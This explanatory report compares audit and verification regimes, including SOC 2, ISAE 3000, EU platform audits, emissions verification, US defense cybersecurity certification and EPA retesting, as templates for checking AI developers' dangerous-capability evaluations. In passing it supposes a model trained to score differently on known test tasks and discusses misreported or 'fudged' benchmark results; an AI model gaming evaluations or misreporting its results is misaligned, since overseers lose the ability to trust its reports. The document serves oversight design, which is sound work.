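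The accusations against the compliance start-up Delve are more serious but unproven. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve used AI agents to gather evidence and prepare reports, and it told Inc. in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers. A whistleblower report then alleged that Delve had fabricated evidence of controls and produced fraudulent audit reports for hundreds of clients. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the founders denied this and blamed a smear campaign of invented claims and selective screenshots. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its program, which one founder described as "parting ways". Mondaq's legal commentary *The Delve Scandal* treated the dispute as unresolved and advised customers to be curious when dozens or hundreds of organizations all report zero incidents.

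### The international standard

SOC 2 covers only the controls over a company's systems and data. ISAE 3000, an international standard, can cover nearly any claim that a practitioner can check against criteria, including a carbon footprint or the developer's figure of 46. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issued the revised version in December 2013.

Because the subject can be almost anything, the practitioner must first decide whether the criteria are suitable. The standard lists five qualities: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners applying them in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. "We tested the model thoroughly" fails on reliability because two competent people could disagree about what counts as thorough. A danger line of 50 might fail on neutrality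 if the developer set it after seeing the score. A company may write its own criteria, but it must make them available to the report's readers. OpenAI's unpublished thresholds for biology and chemistry would be a problem unless the report went only to people who had seen them.

The practitioner then gathers evidence, which must be sufficient and of appropriate quality. Evidence from an independent source is generally more reliable than the company's own statements, and documents are generally more reliable than oral answers. Finally, the practitioner writes one of several conclusions. The table applies them to the claim "From January to June, we logged and reviewed every dangerous-capability test before release."

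| Conclusion | When a practitioner gives it | What it would mean for this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, with reasonable assurance | Extensive work turned up no material error | The claim is fairly stated in all material respects |
| Clean, with limited assurance | Less work turned up no sign of a material error | Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong |
| Qualified | One part contains a material error or lacks evidence | The claim is fairly stated except for the tests run in March |
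| Adverse | Material errors run through the whole claim | The claim is not fairly stated |
| Disclaimer | Evidence is missing on a scale that could undermine the whole claim | We give no conclusion |

An AI evaluation would fall under this general standard, ISAE 3000 (Revised), as sustainability reporting did at first. The IAASB published *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2021) to help practitioners with environmental and social claims, and then wrote a dedicated standard, ISSA 5000. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025), the new standard replaces ISAE 3000 for sustainability work on periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026.

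### Audits of the largest platforms in Europe

The nearest precedent for assurance on algorithms is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor assesses how well the company meets its legal duties, which include explaining its recommender systems, which choose what users see, and assessing the "systemic" risks its service creates, such as disinformation. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) traces the demand for such checks to doubts about whether the data that platforms published about themselves were reliable and complete.

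Accounting and consulting firms do most of these audits, and the company under audit pays them. Nineteen services published first-round Digital Services Act audit reports at the end of 2024. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counted adverse or qualified opinions for 18 of them. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives 84 percent negative, or 16 of 19. The difference probably comes from two reports that KPMG appears to class as having no overall opinion. As an audit firm, KPMG has a stake in this market, so its comments on audit quality deserve some caution.

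For the second round, KPMG examined 23 reports. Nineteen had a negative overall opinion, one was positive and one was positive with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Most overall opinions were negative even though 79 percent of the opinions on individual duties were positive, 15 percent were positive with comments and only 6 percent were negative, down from 11 percent the year before. A platform has dozens of duties, and failing one is generally enough to make its overall opinion negative. Because nearly every platform fails, the overall opinion does little to distinguish a careless platform from one that was late with a few notices.

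Auditors also treated similar facts differently. Those who examined Facebook and Instagram withheld an overall opinion because the European Commission, which enforces the law, had so many open investigations. X's auditor gave it a negative overall opinion because it was under several investigations, even though it had no negative opinion on any individual duty. KPMG found that reports did not consistently disclose how the auditors had tested each duty.

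The results varied with how specific the duty was. Article 16.5 requires platforms to notify people promptly of decisions about the content they report, and to tell them how to appeal. Auditors can check this against a sample of notices, and 43 percent of the reports had a negative opinion on it. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk received some of the highest numbers of "positive with comments" opinions, which KPMG attributes to how broadly and subjectively they can be read. Auditors gave no negative opinions on recommender systems in the second round, though KPMG thought platforms still explained too little about how these systems weigh different factors. Auditors may have found fewer faults because the platforms had improved, or because vague duties are harder to fail.

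The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found auditors reluctant to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks in any depth, especially the risks from recommender systems. It also found that platforms had defined some of the benchmarks for compliance themselves. An audit opinion based on such a benchmark can't settle whether the platform did what the law requires.

An auditor that gives more critical opinions may lose the client. FTI Consulting, which audited X, was more critical than other firms were, including on duties that the Commission was already investigating. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025) reports that X then hired a different auditor, BDO, rather than work through FTI's recommendations.

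One practice from these audits would transfer well to AI testing. At the online retailer Zalando, auditors never found the company's controls sufficient to support an opinion, so they always did some substantive testing, which means checking outcomes directly. For the developer's score of 46, this would mean rescoring the answers instead of checking that somebody had approved the score, which would expose the faulty scoring program.

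### What AI developers' current reports and certificates cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer business customers SOC 2 Type 2 reports, which mainly cover the security of customer data in the products those customers buy. A bank that sends documents to a model can learn from the report how the developer restricts access to those documents and responds to a break-in. These controls are somewhat relevant to catastrophic risk, because good access rules and tamper-resistant logs also protect test records. Whether they protect the model itself from theft depends on which systems the company included in the report's scope.

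Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI developers to cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI system, information security, and wider social harms such as dependence on AI. A standard SOC 2 report deals mostly with information security, so an auditor could give a developer a clean report without seeing a dangerous-capability test or learning that the company has a threshold for one.

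ISO 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023, deals more directly with AI. It covers an organization's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to govern its AI work. The organization must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, assign responsibility for them, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certification body checks this and normally returns every year during a three-year cycle. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate.

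A certifier working under ISO 42001 can check whether a developer has a process for testing its models and follows it. The standard doesn't prescribe dangerous-capability tests or set the score at which a model is too risky to release, and the certifier gives no opinion on any particular result. As with SOC 2, the organization sets the scope. The public certificate identifies the organization, the scope and the dates but, unlike a SOC 2 report, doesn't include the auditor's tests or a list of exceptions.

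The AICPA has proposed changes to the Trust Services Criteria, and KPMG expects the revision to address AI. The announcement is about companies that use AI to deliver services or operate their controls, such as a payroll firm whose software approves access requests. Customers of such a firm would benefit, but the revision wouldn't give an auditor a way to judge whether 100 research tasks were a sound test of a model. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors define such criteria themselves instead of only validating the company's choices. That would take the decision away from the developer, but two auditors could still reach different conclusions about the same 46 until auditors agreed on common criteria.

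## How do emissions markets check figures that companies measure themselves?

Auditors in emissions trading check companies' figures against a detailed common standard, which auditors of AI developers lack. In the EU Emissions Trading System, power plants, factories and airlines measure their own greenhouse gas emissions and give the state one allowance for every tonne they emit. Companies can buy and sell allowances, so underreporting saves money. The monitoring rules published by EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's law database, use a reference price of €80 per allowance for cost calculations. At that price, a plant that hid 10,000 tonnes would gain €800,000.

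The authorities regulate how companies measure their emissions and check what they report. The European Commission (2022) describes the aim in a guide for operators as "a tonne emitted is a tonne reported". The procedure is called monitoring, reporting and verification.

### A plan before the first measurement

A company that runs a plant (the operator) must write a monitoring plan and have the national authority approve it before the monitoring period begins, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*. The plan fixes the method, which can be continuous measurement of the gas in the plant's chimney or a calculation from the amount of fuel burned, the energy in that fuel and the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy. The operator must also show that its meters are accurate enough, submit a risk assessment, and state which post is responsible for each procedure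 and where the records are kept. The records must allow the verifier and the authority to reproduce the final figure, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018).

Significant changes, such as a new fuel or a new way of sampling, need new approval. An operator who isn't sure whether a change is significant must use both the old and new methods in parallel and keep both results. Once the authority approves the change, only results from the new method count. These rules make it hard for an operator to try two methods and quietly report the lower figure.

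The rules also limit how much operators must spend on accuracy. Suppose a plant emits 100,000 tonnes a year, its fuel meter has an uncertainty of 5 percent, and the next grade of accuracy requires 2.5 percent. The improvement of 2.5 percentage points corresponds to 2,500 tonnes a year, worth €200,000 at the reference price of €80 a tonne. The operator can refuse the better meter as unreasonably expensive only if it would cost more than €200,000 a year.

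### What the verifier does

After each year, the operator writes an emissions report and hires a verifier to check it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) requires the verifier to be independent of both the operator and the authority. A national accreditation body must also have confirmed the verifier's competence for that type of plant. The verifier works toward reasonable assurance.

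1. The verifier studies the plant and analyzes the risks. It asks where errors are likely, and whether the operator's own controls would catch them. Fuel weights that a clerk types in by hand, for example, deserve more attention than an automatic meter reading.
2. It writes a plan for testing controls and sampling data, with larger samples where the risk is higher.
3. It traces figures back to their original source, recalculates them and compares them with outside records. Fuel invoices and delivery notes are among the evidence.
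4. It visits the site to inspect the measuring devices, interview staff and look for emission sources missing from the report. A verifier can skip the visit only for certain simple, unmanned or remote plants, and usually needs the authority's approval. It can't skip the visit in its first year with a plant, or when it hasn't been there in the previous two years.
5. If a sample contains an error, the verifier asks for the cause and decides whether to sample more. The operator must correct the error.
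6. A reviewer who took no part in the work checks the file, and the verifier issues its opinion.

Under the EU's rules, the verifier gives one of four opinions: the report is satisfactory, the report contains material errors that the operator didn't correct, the verifier lacked the evidence to judge, or breaches of the monitoring plan left too much unclear. An accountant could sign a report as fair "except for" one part, but an EU verifier can't.

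If a company's monitoring plan breaks the monitoring rules, the verifier must report it even if the authority has already approved the plan.

### An error of 11,875 tonnes

A hypothetical coal-fired plant reports that it burned 80,000 tonnes of coal. Each tonne contains 25 gigajoules of energy, and each gigajoule releases 0.095 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the plant reports 80,000 × 25 × 0.095 = 190,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The verifier adds up the supplier's invoices, adjusts for changes in the coal stockpile, and finds that the plant burned 85,000 tonnes. The unreported 5,000 tonnes released 11,875 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

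Whether the error is material depends on the size of the plant. The threshold is 5 percent of reported emissions for plants that emit up to 500,000 tonnes a year, and 2 percent for larger ones. (These levels come from the text in force in January 2025. The Commission amended parts of the regulation that June, and an European Commission proposal aims to simplify the monitoring, reporting and verification rules.)

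| | Plant in the example | Same plant, smaller error | Plant ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported emissions (tonnes) | 190,000 | 190,000 | 1,900,000 |
| Emissions left out (tonnes) | 11,875 | 7,125 | 71,250 |
| Error as a share of the report | 6.25% | 3.75% | 3.75% |
| Threshold | 5%, or 9,500 | 5%, or 9,500 | 2%, or 38,000 |
| Material? | Yes | Not by size alone | Yes |

The operator must also correct errors below the materiality threshold. If it refuses, the verifier can treat such an error as material because of its nature or circumstances. For example, leaving out a boiler on purpose might count as material, while a typing mistake would not.

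In the first case, the operator will normally correct its figure to 201,875 tonnes and receive a satisfactory opinion. It must submit the verified report by March 31 and surrender its allowances by September 30. If it surrenders too few, it pays €100 for each missing tonne, a sum that rises with inflation, and the authorities publish its name. Surrendering only 190,000 allowances would bring a penalty of nearly €1.2 million, and the operator would still owe the missing ones.

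### Missing data count against the operator

When a meter breaks or records go missing, the operator must fill the gap with conservative data, using a method the authority has approved, under the rule reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 66 Treatment of data gaps for emissions reporting*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) defines "conservative" as using a set of assumptions that ensures emissions aren't underestimated.

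Suppose the plant's meter fails for ten days. The plant emits about 520 tonnes on an average day and 600 on its busiest days. Using the average would add 5,200 tonnes to the report, while using the busiest-day figure would add 6,000. With the more cautious figure, the operator needs 800 more allowances, which cost €64,000 at the reference price, giving it a reason to repair the meter quickly.

If a plant's operator does not submit a verified report by the deadline, the competent authority makes its own conservative estimate of the plant's emissions, as set out in Better Regulation's *Article 70 Determination of emissions by the competent authority*. An operator that stalls or withholds evidence can therefore expect a higher figure than its own.

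### Where the checking failed

Verification opinions alone can't show how well the EU system works. Verifiers record corrected errors in their internal files, and the report that reaches the authority describes only the errors that remain. If nearly all opinions in a year are satisfactory, it could be because operators measured well, verifiers caught their mistakes, or verifiers missed them. The authority can ask to see a verifier's internal files, which would help it tell which explanation is right.

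The evidence of failure is clearer in China's national carbon market, which opened in July 2021 and at first covered power plants, most of them coal-fired. A plant's emissions depend partly on the carbon content of its coal. Plants could have samples tested in a laboratory or use a default value, which China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment had set high to encourage testing. The high default also gave plants a reason to falsify laboratory results, since a false result could cut their reported emissions without their burning any less coal.

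In March 2022 the ministry publicly named four companies over false or unreliable emissions data. They included a coal-testing laboratory and consultancies that verified plants' reports. The ministry accused one consultancy of tampering with test reports and telling plants to prepare false coal samples. It also criticized verifiers for perfunctory checks and for conclusions that didn't match the facts. Provincial governments commission verification in this market, so the verifiers didn't depend on the plants for those contracts.

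The failure occurred partly because carbon content is easier to falsify than the quantity of coal. A supplier's invoice shows how much coal a plant bought, but a verifier may have only the laboratory's report for carbon content. If the laboratory or the consultant cooperates in the fraud, the paperwork is complete and consistent, and a verifier who reads only paperwork will approve it.

China changed both the incentives and the checks. The ministry lowered the default value by about 8 percent that same month, which reduced the reward for faking a test. It also required plants to upload key data and supporting records every month, which left less time to rewrite them. Under a State Council regulation in force since May 2024, a plant that falsifies its report can be fined five to ten times its illegal gains. The regulation also bars a firm from both preparing and reviewing emissions reports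 in the same province. These changes are sensible, but they don't create an outside record of the coal's carbon content.

### What AI testing could borrow

Prior approval of the test plan is probably the most useful practice to borrow. The invented developer described earlier ran its 100 research tasks five times and reported only the lowest count, 46. An approved plan would have stated in advance how many runs to make and how to combine them. If the plan had called for the average of the five runs, the result would have been 50.6, above the danger line of 50. The plan would also have specified the model version, the scoring program and how much effort staff put into drawing out the model's abilities.

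Filing a plan with an outsider would also have addressed METR's complaint about OpenAI's unpublished thresholds, because someone outside the company would have held a dated copy even if the public never saw it.

The EU's approach to changes in how emissions are measured would also suit AI testing. Developers often have to replace a test because their models have become too good for it, and it is then hard to tell whether a different result comes from the model or the new test. Running both tests on the same model, as an operator does with its old and new methods when it is unsure about a change, would help readers compare results across the two.

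Approving a test plan in advance carries a risk that emissions authorities don't face. A developer that knows exactly which tasks will count could train its model to score differently on them, whereas a power plant can't make its coal emit less by knowing how the verifier will count it. Brundage and colleagues want a standardized audit process that still leaves auditors free to choose specific methods, adjust the scope as problems emerge and protect their criteria against gaming. A workable compromise would fix the rules in advance but let the verifier keep some of the tasks secret until the test.

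Accreditation is easier to transfer to AI. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting AI auditors through a program with several tiers and specialty endorsements. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB in American accounting, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They argue that without high quality standards, auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. The EU accredits emissions verifiers in a similar way. A verifier qualified for one activity can't automatically take on another, and the accreditation body can examine its files. An AI equivalent would stop a firm qualified only in computer security from signing off tests of biological weapons knowledge.

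Emissions verifiers' contracts also give them extra paid time when they find errors. A verifier that finds a serious fault late in the process needs time to pursue it. OpenAI's outside reviewers, by comparison, worked under the 14-day limit on recommendations.

Accreditation certifies a verifier's competence but doesn't prevent collusion, and the firms that China's ministry exposed were established ones. The authority still has to inspect some plants itself, or at least repeat some of the verifier's work. A test of reforms to pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat included such repeat checks.

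Conservative defaults would change how developers handle gaps in their evidence. Suppose the scoring program crashed on six of the 100 tasks and the developer counted all six as failures, giving the score of 46. A conservative rule would count them as solved, which would raise the score to 52 and put the model over the danger line. The developer could avoid this by repairing the program and repeating the six tasks.

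METR's reviews of Anthropic contain gaps of this sort, such as the training environments that Anthropic's scan missed and the survey question that one employee never answered. A conservative verifier would have treated the unscanned environments as suspect and the missing answer as a yes until Anthropic filled the gaps. Evidence like Anthropic's human check of the missed environments could justify dropping such an assumption.

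When test data are missing, the cautious assumption is that the model succeeded if the test measures a dangerous ability, and that the safeguard failed if it measures a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests about weapons. The Chinese case also shows that the harsher the default for missing data, the more a company gains by inventing data to avoid it. A verifier should therefore examine data that fill a gap more closely than the rest.

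### What AI testing can't borrow

Emissions markets count tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne from a cement works equals a tonne from an airline, so the authorities can add tonnes up, price them, and set the size of a material error as a percentage. A percentage doesn't suit AI test scores, because the importance of an error depends on how close the score is to a danger line. If that line is 50 solved tasks, correcting a count from 12 to 17 changes it by 42 percent but leaves the model far below the line, while correcting 49 to 50 changes it by only 2 percent but crosses it. A fixed percentage would therefore flag the first error, which is harmless, and miss the second, which is serious.

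Under the EU's definition, an error also counts as material if it could affect how the authority treats the report, whatever the error's size. This part of the definition would still work for AI test scores, provided that the developer has said what it will do at each score.

AI developers also have no equivalent of the coal supplier. The amount of fuel a plant burns determines its emissions within narrow limits, and the supplier keeps its own record of the fuel it sold. Verifiers can similarly check an airline's list of flights against data from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, to find any missing from the report. An airline that emits less than 25,000 tonnes a year can submit a report that Eurocontrol's system generated, with no further verification.

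A cloud company's computing bills are the closest thing AI testing has to an outside record. But an hour of processor time could go to a dangerous-capability test, a training experiment or a customer's question, and no formula converts hours into a test score. Almost every figure in a system card is therefore more like the carbon content of Chinese coal than its weight, because it comes from the developer, which has an interest in the result, or from someone the developer has hired.

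Methods for measuring emissions are also stable. Operators can calibrate a meter against accepted reference materials, and they must use the same method from year to year unless the authority approves a change. AI researchers have no reference model whose danger they know independently. An older model can serve as a rough substitute, as o3 did for gpt-oss, but only if someone has assessed it soundly. Two competent teams may also get different scores for the same model because one team tried harder or had better tools.

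Emissions verifiers check a year that has already ended, and an operator that left out tonnes can buy the missing allowances later. The late correction does little harm because the climate responds to total emissions over many years. But a developer that releases the weights of a dangerous model can't take them back, so a verifier has to finish before the release. The verifier would have days or weeks for work that emissions verifiers can spread over months.

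## When do US defense cybersecurity rules accept self-assessment?

Under the US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a company that handles only routine contract information assesses its own security. The department relies on tens of thousands of suppliers and planned stricter checks for those doing more sensitive work. A company with sensitive technical data would usually hire a private assessor, and government inspectors would assess companies working on the most critical programs. The department started the program in November 2025 and suspended the outside assessments eight months later, before most contracts required them.

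### What each level protects

The required cybersecurity level depends on the information a contractor holds. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, distinguishes two types. Federal contract information is material that the government supplies, or pays a company to produce, and doesn't intend to publish. A delivery schedule might qualify. Controlled unclassified information, such as the technical drawings for a weapon part, isn't secret, but a law or government policy requires or permits safeguards for it. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that set up the certification program, adds a third level for controlled information in the most critical programs.

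| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Federal contract information | Controlled unclassified information | Controlled unclassified information in the most critical programs |
| Security requirements | 15 | 110 | The 110 from Level 2, plus 24 |
| Who assesses under the full plan | The contractor | A private assessor for most contracts, the contractor for the rest | Government assessors, after a private assessor has certified Level 2 |
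| How often | Every year | Every three years | Every three years |
| Who assesses during the suspension | The contractor | The contractor | Officials can't require this level |

The officials who manage a purchase write the level into the contract. Unlike a company getting a SOC 2 report, the contractor can't pick its own controls. The 110 requirements come from a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171, and cover matters such as who can open a file and how staff prove their identity when they log in. Assessors divide them into 320 smaller points to check, which are far more detailed than any criteria for AI evaluations.

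A contractor must meet all 15 requirements at Level 1. At Level 2 it can pass conditionally with some gaps, but it must close them within 180 days.

### Why the department wanted outside assessors

The 110 requirements are older than CMMC. Defense contracts had required companies with controlled information to meet them since the end of 2017, and the department mostly took the companies' word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general reported that contractors weren't consistently applying the required safeguards. The department announced CMMC the next year.

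The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits the private assessors, wrote to the department that contractors had misreported how far they met the standard, and that self-assessment had failed even under threat of prosecution. It gave no failure rate, and it would lose much of its purpose if the department returned permanently to self-assessment.

The Cyber AB's account of its own experience is more useful. It had to meet the same 110 requirements, and it admitted that its self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor" of the practice assessment and government assessment that followed. It blamed a conflict of interest among security staff, because any gap they report to management can look like their own failure. This admission also helps the Cyber AB's argument, but the explanation is plausible and applies in part to AI developers. An evaluation team would be embarrassed to report that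 its own scoring program was broken, but not to find a dangerous ability, though that finding may delay a colleague's launch.

Contractors may also be honestly overconfident. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covers two surveys of defense contractors that suggest this. Kiteworks and CyberSheath, the firms behind the surveys, sell compliance products and services, so they gain when contractors worry about proving compliance.

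### A signature that can lead to a lawsuit

Even where CMMC lets contractors assess themselves, a senior company official must affirm that the company meets the requirements, after each assessment and every year thereafter, in a government database called the Supplier Performance Risk System. At Level 2, the company's status lapses if nobody signs. *CMMC Updates*, a guide from the North Carolina Military Business Center, points out that the signed affirmation is a representation to the government, so the suspension puts more weight on accurate self-assessments.

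A company that makes a false affirmation can be sued under the False Claims Act, a civil law against cheating the government out of money. If it loses, it can owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. The law covers reckless disregard for the truth as well as deliberate lies, but not honest mistakes. A private person who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) warned contractors that the Justice Department was still using the act to investigate security failures.

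Self-assessments can be far from accurate. Contractors score themselves on the 110 requirements on a scale from −203 to 110. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was −142. The company didn't correct the government's database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. The rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed in 2022 to pay $9 million after its former senior director of cybersecurity accused it of misrepresenting its compliance to win contracts.

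Whistleblowers started both cases. The MORSECORP consultant did an outside assessor's job and got an accurate result, but reported only to the client, which kept the wrong score on file for almost a year. Legal liability gives officials a reason to ask questions before signing and insiders a reason to come forward, but it does little about errors that nobody inside the company has noticed.

An AI developer's chief executive could sign a similar statement about the company's tests. As with an attestation, the signature would matter only if the statement were specific enough to be false. The False Claims Act protects only public money, so it could apply to a developer that lied about its tests to win a federal contract, but generally not to one that published the same lie in a system card. Lawmakers would have to create a separate penalty for lies in system cards.

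### The suspension of Phase 2

According to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026), the department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025 with self-assessments. Phase 2 was to add private assessments for Level 2 on November 10, 2026. Level 3 would follow in 2027, and all requirements would apply in 2028.

The Department of War suspended Phase 2 on July 13, 2026, before it started, and gave a task force 60 days to review the program. In the department's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that the costs were prohibitive, especially for small businesses, and that there weren't enough assessors to meet the November deadline.

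The figures support her view of the deadline. Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* (2026) gives official estimates that about 76,000 businesses would need a private assessment, costing $104,670 to $117,768 each. By August 2026, the Cyber AB counted about 2,000 contractors with Level 2 certificates, just over 110 assessment firms and just over 1,100 certified assessors. Each assessment takes at least three assessors, so they could form about 370 teams. Assessing 76,000 businesses every three years would require each team to complete nearly 70 assessments a year.

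The Cyber AB argued that the program was on course to have enough assessors by the end of 2028, when the rollout would be complete. But experts quoted in Host's *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (2026) wanted thousands of assessors instead of around 100, to shorten waits and lower fees. In March, Congress's audit office, GAO, had urged the department in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) to address external factors that could impede the program.

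The evidence on cost is more mixed. At a House hearing on November 18, the head of a five-person company said it had received a quote of just under $200,000, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. That is nearly $40,000 per employee, but the quote covered preparation and repairs as well as the assessor. The contractor already owed the government most of that security work. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* says the suspension changes how the department checks contractors but not their security obligations. The suspension therefore saves a company the assessor's fee, and the company saves more only by putting off work that its contracts require.

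The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for industry comments. Over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), as might be expected from companies that would have paid for the assessments. In September the department told contracting officers to remove private assessments from contracts. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. But Phase 2 was still on hold at the November hearing. Two days later, MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* reported that the official who had suspended it was moving to the White House.

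For now, the department relies on self-assessments and a small number of government inspections, but some large contractors still demand certificates from their suppliers. In a survey by Redspin, a company that carries out certification assessments, only 23.3 percent of prime contractors (those that deal directly with the department) said they were relaxing the requirement. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* also reports that 78.2 percent of all respondents were still working toward certification or already had it. Buyers with their own security concerns can keep requiring outside checks after the government stops, at least for a while.

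### Could AI testing use the same tiers?

CMMC requires more outside checking for more sensitive information. The same approach makes sense for AI, since a program that sorts photographs doesn't need an audit by biologists. But the Defense Department can set a level before it signs a contract because it usually knows how sensitive its own drawings are. A regulator doesn't know how risky a new AI model is, so it has to assign a tier using some feature of the model or the company as a proxy.

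Training compute, the computation used to train a model, is the easiest feature to use in advance. The developer has to plan for it, and a cloud provider's bills offer some outside evidence. But developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold would gradually let more dangerous models through. Inexpensive further training can also change a model's behavior, as when OpenAI trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests.

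Revenue, which some state AI laws use as part of their thresholds, is also easy to check, and a revenue threshold would exempt the five-person company. But revenue is a weak indicator of danger, because a start-up with no sales can publish a model that anyone can download.

Capability is the feature that matters, but a regulator learns about it from tests that the developer runs. Suppose that models scoring below the danger line of 50 go in the self-assessment tier, and the rest need an outside check. The invented developer reported 46 because its scoring program was faulty, when the true count was 51. Its model would wrongly qualify for self-assessment and skip the outside check, which was the check most likely to find the error.

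A regulator could avoid this circularity by presuming that certain models need an outside check. A model would start in a tier that requires one if it was trained with more computing than any model verifiers had already examined, or if its predecessor came close to a danger line. The developer could move it to a lower tier only with results that a verifier had confirmed. Emissions trading uses similar conservative defaults, under which missing data count against the operator.

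The CMMC experience shows the burden such a presumption might create. At the November hearing, contractors told Congress that officials often mark too much information as controlled, which can force a company to secure a whole package of data when only a small part is sensitive. The head of the five-person company said the department's own task force had identified clearer marking as the best way to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. Another witness wanted subcontractors to be able to question a marking and get an answer by a fixed deadline. An AI regulator that errs on the side of caution would need something similar, or small developers with harmless models would wait in the same queue as everyone else.

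Someone also has to assign the tier. A developer has a reason to choose a low tier for itself, while a verifier that earns fees from outside checks has a reason to choose a high one. A government body has neither incentive, but it needs technical staff, and political priorities can change. The Defense Department removed outside assessments from its contracts within a few months of a change in policy.

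Timing is also a difficulty, because a defense contractor is supposed to secure its network before it receives sensitive drawings, whereas an AI developer creates the dangerous model itself and may discover the danger only after the model has been running on its own computers for weeks. Protection against theft and staff misuse therefore has to match the tier the developer expects, before tests confirm it. A developer that waits for the score will guard the model too lightly during the period when it knows least about it.

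Models also change after a check. Under CMMC, a company that makes a significant change to a certified network must pay for another complete assessment. The Cyber AB thinks this discourages contractors from improving their security, and it wants assessors to be able to check only what has changed. That approach works less well for a model than for a network. An engineer can often show that a new server doesn't affect the payroll system, but a short round of extra training can alter a model's behavior on tasks unrelated to the training data. A verifier would need to repeat at least some of the dangerous-capability tests after each substantial update, even if the developer calls it minor.

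## How much can a verifier catch by re-running a sample of evaluations?

US regulators have checked car makers' own tests for decades by repeating some of them. Manufacturers test their own vehicles, usually pre-production prototypes, and send the emissions and fuel-economy results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency repeats roughly 15 to 20 percent of the tests at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. It has caught some manufacturers this way, but for years it missed Volkswagen, which had written software to pass the tests.

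An AI verifier who wants to work the same way has to decide what to repeat, which results to check, and how large a difference to treat as an error.

### Three ways to repeat a test

Take again the invented developer whose model solved 46 of 100 research tasks, just under its danger line of 50.

The easiest check is to re-score the model's saved answers from the original run, using the verifier's own scoring program or experts. This will catch correct answers that the developer's program wrongly rejected. Re-scoring can be exact. For example, the software released with *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) assesses saved records of AI agents' test runs offline and gives byte-for-byte identical output when run again on the same files. Re-scoring is less exact when another AI model does the grading, because its verdicts can vary. It also can't show whether the saved answers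 came from the right model or whether the developer's staff tried hard to bring out its abilities.

A verifier can instead re-run the developer's code on the same model and collect new answers. This exposes results that don't repeat, undisclosed settings, and differences between the version tested and the version sold. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta was accused of the last of these in 2025 over its Llama 4 model. The company denied it, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that it had "fudged" the results. A re-run that uses the developer's scoring program would still reject the five correct answers, so the verifier should re-score the new outputs as well.

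The most demanding check is to rebuild the test independently, with new tasks, prompts and supporting software aimed at the same ability. This can expose unsuitable tasks, tasks that had leaked into the model's training data, and weak elicitation. But a different score is hard to interpret because the tasks, prompts and software have all changed, and the verifier may have made mistakes of its own.

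| | Re-scoring saved outputs | Re-running the developer's code | Rebuilding the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors it can expose | Faulty scoring programs, wrong answer keys | Wrong model version, undisclosed settings, results that don't repeat | Unsuitable or leaked tasks, weak elicitation |
| Errors it leaves in place | Anything that went wrong before scoring | Flaws in the tasks or the scoring program | Mistakes the verifier makes itself |
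| Access it needs | Outputs and correct answers | The exact model, prompts, tools and code | The model, often with its safeguards off |
| Computing it needs | Almost none | About as much as the original test | As much or more, plus weeks of expert work |

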